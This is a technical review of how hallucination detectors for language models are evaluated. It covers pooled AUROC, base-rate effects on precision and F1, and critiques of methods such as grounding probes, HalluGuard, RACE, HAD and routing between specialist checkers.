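Suppose a detector gives every correct history answer a score of 0.1 and every wrong one 0.3. On algebra, it gives every correct answer 0.5 and every wrong one 0.7. Its AUROC is 1 on each task.

If we pool equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the algebra and history tasks, the AUROC is 0.75. A wrong algebra answer always scores higher than a correct answer from either task. A wrong history answer scores higher than a correct history answer but lower than a correct algebra answer. Wrong answers therefore score higher in three of the four equally common pairings of a wrong answer with a correct one.

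A threshold of 0.2 would catch every error but also flag every correct algebra answer, while a threshold of 0.6 would flag no correct answers but miss every error in history. Using 0.2 for history and 0.6 for algebra would catch every error without flagging any correct answers. A product that only marks algebra homework could simply use 0.6. A general chatbot would first have to classify the question, and an answer that combines a historical date with a calculation would not fit either class.

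Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe ranked arithmetic questions well, but with the threshold chosen on trivia, its accuracy on them was barely better than guessing. Neither Song and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report how well a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another.

Pooling can thus hide good performance, as in the history and algebra example, or hide poor performance, as in RAGTruth.

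### What happens when errors are rare

Even if a detector is equally good on every task, its precision depends on the base rate of wrong answers. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of correct ones. If 40% of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 320 of the 400 wrong answers and 120 of the 600 correct ones, so its precision is 320/440, or 73%.

If only 5% of the answers are wrong, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 190 of the 950 correct ones. Precision falls to 40/230, or 17%, so about five in six warnings are false alarms. In general, if t is the share of wrong answers that the detector catches, f is the share of correct answers that it flags, and b is the base rate:

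precision = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

The AUROC is the same in both cases, but F1 for the wrong answers falls from 0.76 to 0.29 only because the second task has fewer wrong answers. The lower F1 therefore doesn't mean that the detector failed on that task.

Base rates of error vary widely between studies. About 86% of GPT-4o's AIME solutions were wrong in Muhammed and colleagues' test, while 9.3% of GPT-4's test answers in RAGTruth contained a hallucination. Because F1 depends on the base rate, a difference in F1 between two such datasets can't be attributed to the kind of error alone.

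### One probe on answers from six models

*Grounding Probes* provides a real example of these effects. For this paper, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski trained one probe in October 2026 to detect hallucinations in text from several models. They passed the document, question and answer through a second model, the observer, and recorded its hidden states instead of those of the model that wrote the answer. They averaged the observer's hidden states at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, and a linear probe turned the average into a probability.

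This approach works even on answers from GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders cannot record. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth answers and tested it on 2,700 others, where it reached an AUROC of 0.894 with Qwen2.5-14B as the observer. The table breaks this score down by the model that wrote the answers and includes LettuceDetect-large, a bigger version of the text classifier that Shapiro and colleagues compared with HALT.

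| Source of the answers | Share wrong | LettuceDetect-large | Grounding probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| All answers pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 |

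*AUROC on RAGTruth, from Rathmayr and colleagues.*

The probe's AUROC is 0.857 averaged over the six models and 0.859 averaged over the three tasks. The researchers note that pooling the models' answers raises it to 0.894 because a detector gets credit for giving Mistral's answers higher scores than GPT-4's.

Pooling matters even more for weaker detectors. MiniCheck has a pooled AUROC of 0.663 on these answers but only 0.490 to 0.605 within the separate tasks. Ranking the answers by length alone gives 0.664, so judged by the pooled figure, MiniCheck is about as informative as answer length. Length explains little of the probe's success, however. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

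At a threshold of 0.5, the probe has an F1 of 0.763 on the pooled answers, close to the best that any threshold could achieve. Its F1 falls to about 0.40 on the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, only about 10% of which are wrong.

The lower base rate of errors could by itself explain most of this drop. The hypothetical detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers would have an F1 of 0.74 at a base rate of 34.9% and 0.44 at 10%. The probe is also somewhat worse at ranking the answers from these two models, which may account for the rest. A developer who moved the probe from Mistral to GPT-4 would get far more false alarms per real error and need to choose a new threshold.

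Which detector is better depends on the measure. The probe has a higher pooled AUROC than LettuceDetect-large (0.894 vs. 0.864) but a lower F1 at the default threshold (0.763 vs. 0.792). Averaging the two detectors' scores raises AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 0.820. The average still does poorly when errors are rare, with an F1 of only 0.56 to 0.58 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

### How far the probe transfers

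Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether the probe would work on text from a new model by retraining it with each of the six models left out in turn. They estimate that leaving a model out lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. One set of weights can therefore work on text from several models, at least when the tasks stay the same.

Without training on HaluEval, the RAGTruth probe had an AUROC there of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summarisation, depending on the observer. The apparently strong transfer on question answering may owe a lot to HaluEval's shortcuts, since wrong answers there tend to be longer. Length alone also predicts errors in RAGTruth's question-answering task, with an AUROC of 0.712, so the probe may have learned to use length.

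The results on dialogue and summarisation are still better than the near-chance scores that Dubanowska and colleagues got on SQuAD. Probe design may explain part of the difference, since Dubanowska and colleagues used the last token's hidden state, while Rathmayr and colleagues averaged over the whole answer. In a separate test, averaging gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803 across the four observers, compared with 0.632 to 0.703 for the second-to-last token alone.

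Rathmayr and colleagues also compressed the hidden states to 512 numbers to limit how closely the probe could fit its training data. Without compression, and with the default penalty on large weights, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training answers but only 0.801 on the test answers. A stronger penalty worked about as well as compression. Poor transfer in other studies may therefore come partly from probes that memorised their training data, rather than from a lack of shared signals.

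Despite these precautions, the probe worked better on some datasets than on others. Even within summarization, its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's news summaries. The researchers did not test it on mathematics, code or logic.

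## Systems that combine several signals

Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores of two detectors, and the average was better at finding unsupported claims about documents than either detector alone. A system that also has to catch reasoning errors must combine signals that are much less alike. The way it combines them determines whether it is one detector or several detectors behind one interface.

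### A network that compares an answer with its reasoning

The detector that Song and colleagues propose as a cure for the split between facts and logic makes the language model respond three times:

1. The model answers the question directly.
2. It answers again, this time reasoning step by step.
3. It reads its own direct answer and guesses what the question was.

Comparing the guessed question with the real one tests whether the answer fits. If the two differ greatly, something has probably gone wrong. The comparison is weak evidence about facts, though, because a false answer such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" still leads back to the right question.

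The detector cuts the written reasoning into short units at words like "therefore" and "because", converts each unit into a vector, and compresses the sequence into one vector, h_CoT. Separately, a self-attention layer relates the vectors for the question, the direct answer and the guessed question to one another. Its output is H_main. A gate then determines how much the reasoning counts:

g = σ(FFN(H_main)),  ĥ_CoT = g · h_CoT

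FFN is a small neural network and σ is again the logistic function. If the network outputs −2, the gate is 0.12, which shrinks the reasoning vector to 12% of its size. Song and colleagues say that the gate can reduce the weight of reasoning that is unreliable or irrelevant. But its only input is H_main, which does not contain the reasoning. A sound trace and one with a bad step would therefore get the same gate value if the question, direct answer and guessed question were the same. The gate could still learn to rely on reasoning more for mathematics than for trivia, which would make it a soft way of choosing a detector by task.

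Finally, a cross-attention layer compares H_main with the gated reasoning, and a classifier makes the prediction. Cross-attention takes a weighted average of the vectors it attends to, with weights that add up to 1. The equations give it only one such vector, so the weight would always be 1 and the layer could not focus on any particular step. But the paper also has a figure of the layer's weights on individual phrases, where the direct answer "In Ireland they all speak Irish" attends strongly to a mention of two official languages in the reasoning. So the code probably differs from the equations and keeps the whole sequence of units.

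| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.840 (+0.047) | 0.857 (+0.042) | 0.792 (+0.026) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.824 (+0.038) | 0.795 (+0.021) | 0.768 (+0.025) |

*AUROC of the combined detector, with its lead over the best of five other detectors in brackets, from Song and colleagues.*

The combined detector modestly outperforms HaloScope on facts and V-STaR on mathematics, with both language models. Song and colleagues report a margin of about 0.02 for most of these scores but don't explain how they calculated it. The lead on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B is no larger than that margin.

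Removing the hidden states, the reasoning or the guessed question made the detector worse, so each seems to contribute. On TruthfulQA, the full system scored 0.041 above what Song and colleagues call the best component. They did not try averaging the scores of HaloScope and V-STaR, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate fusion adds. Their detector also learns from labelled answers, which HaloScope does not need.

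The GSM8K result may also be easier to get than it looks. Song and colleagues don't specify whether their labels apply to the direct answer or the reasoned one, but the example about Ireland, in which the reasoning corrects a false direct answer, suggests the direct one. If so, the detector judges a bare answer to a word problem but also receives a second, worked solution that is more likely to be right. Checking whether the two answers agree might catch many of the same errors. The answers being judged would also contain no written reasoning steps.

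Song and colleagues don't say whether they trained one network on all three benchmarks or a separate network for each. The first would be a single detector with several inputs, tested on the kinds of question it was trained on, while the second would be one method used to train three detectors. Either way, they didn't leave a benchmark out of training, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a new kind of error.

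### How HalluGuard divides the risk

HalluGuard, the detector from Zeng and colleagues, instead uses one formula derived from a theory of two kinds of hallucination. The theory represents every answer as a vector. Let u* be the vector of the correct answer, u_h that of the answer the model gave, and E[u_h] the average over all the answers it might have given. Adding and subtracting the average changes nothing:

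u* − u_h = (u* − E[u_h]) + (E[u_h] − u_h)

By the triangle inequality, going straight from one point to another is never longer than going through a third, so:

‖u* − u_h‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u_h]‖ + ‖u_h − E[u_h]‖

Zeng and colleagues call the first distance on the right "data-driven" and the second "reasoning-driven". The algebra is sound, but it doesn't justify those names. The first distance measures systematic error, or how far the model is off on average, and the second measures how much a particular answer differs from that average. In their proof, they call the split a bias-variance decomposition, which is its standard statistical name.

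In the earlier multiplication example, the model answered 398 nine times and the correct 408 once. If we treat the numbers as the vectors, the average is 399. For the answer 398, the systematic part of the error is 408 − 399 = 9 and the random part is 399 − 398 = 1. So under the theory, nine tenths of this carrying mistake counts as data-driven.

Conversely, an error caused by missing knowledge can count as nearly all reasoning-driven. The model's ten guesses for the obscure chemist's birth year average 1961.9. If the true year is 1962, the systematic part of the error is only 0.1 years. For the guess 1970, the random part, which counts as reasoning-driven, is 8.1 years.

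The sum is also only an upper limit on the error. When the model happens to give the correct product, 408, both parts equal 9 and the limit is 18, but for the wrong answer, 398, the limit is 10. Ranking the two answers by this limit would rate the correct one as riskier.

Zeng and colleagues go on to limit each part separately:

data-driven part ≤ (1 + k_pt · log O(P, L) + k · ε_mismatch / Signal_k) · inf ‖u* − u‖

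reasoning-driven part ≤ |𝓛| · exp(−Kε²/C) · α(e^(βT) − 1)

In the data-driven limit, P is the number of parameters in the model and L is the length of the prompt. The term ε_mismatch measures how much the prompts differ from the queries, and Signal_k measures how strongly the model's features relate to the task. The last factor is the distance from the correct answer to the nearest one the model can represent. In the reasoning-driven limit, T is the length of the answer, β is the rate at which a disturbance grows per step, and K is the number of sampled answers, which make up the set 𝓛. ε is an error tolerance, and the other letters are constants. With β = 0.1, the factor e^(βT) − 1 is 1.7 for 10 steps and 54 for 40 steps, which reflects the idea that small errors compound in long answers.

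The snowballing idea is plausible, but its formula multiplies a distance by exp(−Kε²/C), a factor taken from an inequality about the probability that a random quantity strays far from its average. The limit on one answer's deviation therefore eventually shrinks as the number of samples K grows, even though drawing more samples cannot change an answer the model has already given.

Zeng and colleagues report that the combined limit closely follows how hallucination risk grows with reasoning depth. But they created the "empirical" risk by adding a little random noise to the theory's own two terms, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

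### The three-part score

HalluGuard cannot compute these limits for a real model, so it uses a substitute:

HalluGuard = det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

K now stands for a matrix based on the neural tangent kernel, a tool from the theory of how neural networks learn. In that theory, each entry measures how much training on one input would change the output for another. In practice, HalluGuard samples ten answers and builds the matrix from the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer, so the entries depend on how similar those hidden states are.

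- The determinant, det(K), is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how far the answers spread in different directions. Zeng and colleagues use it for the data-driven part.
- σ_max is the largest factor by which one step of generation can magnify a disturbance.
- κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. A high value means that slight changes can shift the result a great deal.

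Zeng and colleagues say the step-by-step derivatives that σ_max depends on are intractable for large models, but they don't explain how they estimate σ_max for those models.

The signs of the three terms are inconsistent. Higher σ_max and higher κ both mean more risk, but σ_max raises the score while κ lowers it, because the formula subtracts κ. The role of the determinant is also unclear. The main text derives a limit on the error that falls as det(K) rises, but in the appendix's theorem the limit rises with det(K).

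To see how the formula works, suppose there are only two sampled answers, each represented by a vector of length 1, and ignore σ_max. If the vectors are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1, so det(K) = 1, κ = 1 and the score is 1. If the answers are similar, with a cosine of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so det(K) = 0.19, κ = 19 and the score is 0.19 − 5.89 = −5.70. So, leaving σ_max aside, a high score means that the samples disagree. If HalluGuard treats high scores as signs of error, it should, like semantic entropy, miss an invalid step that every sample repeats.

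HalluGuard's appendix also recommends replacing the determinant with its logarithm, rescaling each part on a validation set so that none dominates, and fitting separate weights for each task when possible. With different weights for facts and mathematics, HalluGuard would be a shared method rather than one fixed formula.

### Do the parts match the two kinds of error?

As evidence that the parts match the two kinds of hallucination, Zeng and colleagues report these correlations:

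| Part of the score | SQuAD | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| det(K) | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| log σ_max − log κ² | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

*From Zeng and colleagues.*

The pattern is striking, but the correlations are with task families, not with labels for individual errors. A similar analysis in the appendix correlates each part of the score with detection performance on a whole benchmark. SQuAD answers are a few words long and MATH-500 solutions run to many lines, so length might explain the difference. A better test would take answers to one set of questions, label each mistake as a false fact or an invalid step, and check whether the matching part of the score rises. The correlations of 0.42 and 0.39 also show that neither part is specific to one kind of benchmark.

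### HalluGuard's results

Zeng and colleagues presented HalluGuard as a poster at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. They also published the code, which should settle the question of the signs. In their slides, they claim that "One detector works across factual, reasoning, and instruction-following regimes" and that the gains are largest on reasoning.

The main comparison includes 11 other detectors but not SAPLMA, which is much harder to beat than most of them. It appears in an additional test:

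| Model | RAGTruth: HalluGuard | RAGTruth: SAPLMA | GSM8K: HalluGuard | GSM8K: SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.692 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.771 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.775 | 0.742 | 0.790 | 0.754 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.846 | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.739 |

*AUROC, from Zeng and colleagues.*

HalluGuard beats SAPLMA in every row and, unlike SAPLMA, needs no hallucination labels. Its average lead is 0.027 on each benchmark, so this test does not support the claim that reasoning benefits most. The lead is also smaller than in the main comparison. With QwQ-32B on RAGTruth, HalluGuard beats SAPLMA by 0.036, compared with 0.069 over the best of the original 11 detectors.

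A bigger concern is that the scores in the table use ROUGE to decide which answers were wrong. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor test of a mathematical solution because a correct derivation can use different words and a wrong one can differ by a single digit. Zeng and colleagues also report results with a language model as the judge of correctness. On GSM8K with four Llama models, HalluGuard's AUROC is 0.752 to 0.790 with ROUGE labels but only 0.605 to 0.644 with the judge's labels. The judge's labels are probably closer to what a user wants to know, so HalluGuard looks like a fairly weak detector of wrong mathematical answers.

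Some published numbers also seem to be misplaced. The reasoning benchmark is labeled BBH, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, in the main results table, but MATH-500 in the caption and text. In the appendix, OPT-6.7B has the same three scores on BBH as on GSM8K, and GPT-2, Mistral-7B and QwQ-32B each have the same scores on TruthfulQA as on HaluEval.

Zeng and colleagues also used HalluGuard to choose between partial solutions while a model was still writing them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.7% to 81.0%. Much of that gain comes from searching among several solutions, whichever score guides the search, because an older confidence measure, the energy score, raised accuracy to 78.0%. On the instruction-following tasks in Natural, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 55.2% to 71.0% with HalluGuard and to 68.6% with the energy score.

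### Checking whether reasoning and answer agree

RACE is a detector for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, start from an identity in information theory:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

For a given question, the joint uncertainty about the reasoning and the answer equals the sum of their separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty they share. If a model keeps answering "New York City" but gives different, partly invented reasoning each time, its uncertainty is low for the answer and high for the reasoning. Wang and colleagues found a very similar case among the answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

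RACE takes the model's main response and five more samples. A second model with 8 billion parameters condenses the reasoning in each response to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores with equal weights:

- how much the final answers vary in meaning
- how strongly the other samples contradict each step of the main reasoning, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer
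- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the other samples' answers
- the share of names and other entities in the full reasoning that are missing from the condensed version, as a sign of speculation

Condensing the reasoning before comparing it matters. When Wang and colleagues compared the raw reasoning and added that score to a measure of answer uncertainty, the combination usually did worse than answer uncertainty alone.

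With answers from QwQ-32B, RACE had an AUROC of 0.810 on HotpotQA and 0.910 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.782 and 0.888 for the best method that used only the answers. On SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.774, below semantic entropy's 0.803. Contradictions between chains of reasoning were the most useful signal in most cases. On HotpotQA with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this signal alone had an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.797 for the full system. The missing-entity score alone performed close to chance, and removing it lowered AUROC by less than 0.005.

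All of these tests use factual questions. RACE uses the reasoning as evidence to decide whether the final answer contains a factual hallucination. Wang and colleagues' labels depend only on the final answer, so their evaluation would count a warning about a correct answer with faulty reasoning as a false alarm. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless describes RACE as penalising outputs that are right for the wrong reasons, such as when a model correctly rejects a loan application but cites the wrong regulation.

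The search experiment by Zeng and colleagues offers a little evidence on mathematics. Using RACE to choose between partial solutions to MATH-500 problems gave 75.1% accuracy, compared with 72.7% without a search and 78.0% with the energy score. Like other sampling methods, RACE would also have difficulty detecting an invalid step that appears in every sample.

RACE combines several signals using fixed weights and doesn't need retraining for each task. Wang and colleagues suggest that adjusting the weights to the task might improve it. RACE takes about 49% longer than generating one response, mostly because it generates extra samples.

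### One text model for 11 types of error

HAD, a family of models, comes closest to a single trained detector. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 to read a task and an output, name the type of error, mark the wrong words and write a correction. Each model does all of this in one pass. Because it reads only text, it can check the output of any language model.

Its training set has about 90,000 examples. GPT-4o produced the faulty ones by altering correct outputs from tasks such as summarisation, dialogue, question answering and GSM8K word problems. The researchers checked the test set by hand. Half of the 2,248 test outputs contain an error. The 14-billion-parameter version correctly classifies 89.1% of the outputs as containing an error or not, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o.

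The average hides large differences between types. Xu and colleagues also tested the factual types with a passage from Wikipedia added to the input:

| Type of error | Without Wikipedia | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly recalled fact | 0.359 | 0.378 |
| Confused or misinterpreted facts | 0.269 | 0.522 |
| Invented person, thing or concept | 0.815 | 0.980 |
| Invented claim about something real | 0.705 | 0.879 |
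| Self-contradiction or flawed reasoning | 0.745 | Not reported |

*F1 for naming the type of error correctly, from Xu and colleagues.*

HAD often marks false facts as correct. Without retrieval, it correctly identifies only 17% of the confused facts and 32% of the wrongly recalled ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of background knowledge, especially in smaller models. These low scores and the gains from retrieval fit the view that a fact checker needs outside evidence, even when it also looks for flawed reasoning.

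The 0.745 only partly measures how well HAD detects reasoning errors, because that type also covers plain contradictions between two statements. Despite its name, the type that Xu and colleagues call "factual inference error" consists of mistakes such as mixing up two people or periods. None of the outside tests is devoted to mathematics or logic, so it is unknown how well HAD finds a bad step in a model-written solution.

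On the real errors in FaithBench, which contains summaries by recent language models, its main 14-billion-parameter version has a balanced accuracy of 51.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A version trained only to decide whether there is an error reaches 57.7%. Mistakes that GPT-4o has planted seem considerably easier to detect.

HAD also marks only one faulty passage per output. In the made-up answer about the Golden Gate and Brooklyn bridges, it could mark the false date or the bad subtraction, but not both. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting an output into smaller pieces first. That works for the date, but a checker needs the surrounding lines to judge whether a deduction follows.

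### Sending each answer to a specialist

A system can also keep its detectors separate and choose between them. Findeis and colleagues' tool-using judge and Su and colleagues' fact checker with a fallback both do this.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* describes another option, in which only outputs that fail a self-consistency test go on to stricter checks. This saves money because most outputs need only the first test. But errors that pass the self-consistency test, such as those the model repeats in every sample, never reach the stricter checks. If the first test flags 60% of errors and the stricter checks confirm 90% of those, the system catches 54% of all errors.

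Routing by task has a different cost. Suppose a fact checker catches 80% of false facts and 10% of invalid steps, a step checker does the reverse, and each wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. A router picks the right checker for 90% of answers with a single error. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Outcome | One checker, chosen by the router | Both checkers |
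|---|---|---|
| Answer with one error: caught | 73% | 82% |
| Answer with both kinds of error: at least one caught | 82% | 97% |
| Answer with both kinds of error: both caught | 8% | 67% |
| Correct answer: wrongly flagged | 10% | 19% |

*A made-up example.*

A better router would help when an answer contains only one kind of error, but not when it contains both, because whichever checker is used will be bad at finding one of them. This matters little if the user only wants a warning, since one detected error is enough to flag the answer. Routing may even be the better choice in that case, because running both checkers nearly doubles the false alarms.

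The router's choice matters much more if the system corrects what it finds. In the answer about the bridges, the gap of 54 years is right only because the two errors cancel. If the router picks the fact checker and the system corrects the date, the subtraction becomes 1937 − 1883 = 54 and the whole answer is right. If it picks the step checker, the system keeps the false date and corrects the subtraction to 1937 − 1893 = 44, which makes the final answer wrong.

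Routing each claim separately would avoid this, because the date could go to a search engine and the subtraction to a calculator. The system would still have to correct the date before redoing the subtraction. The router would also have to send the sentence "it opened 54 years later" to the step checker, since a fact checker would accept it.
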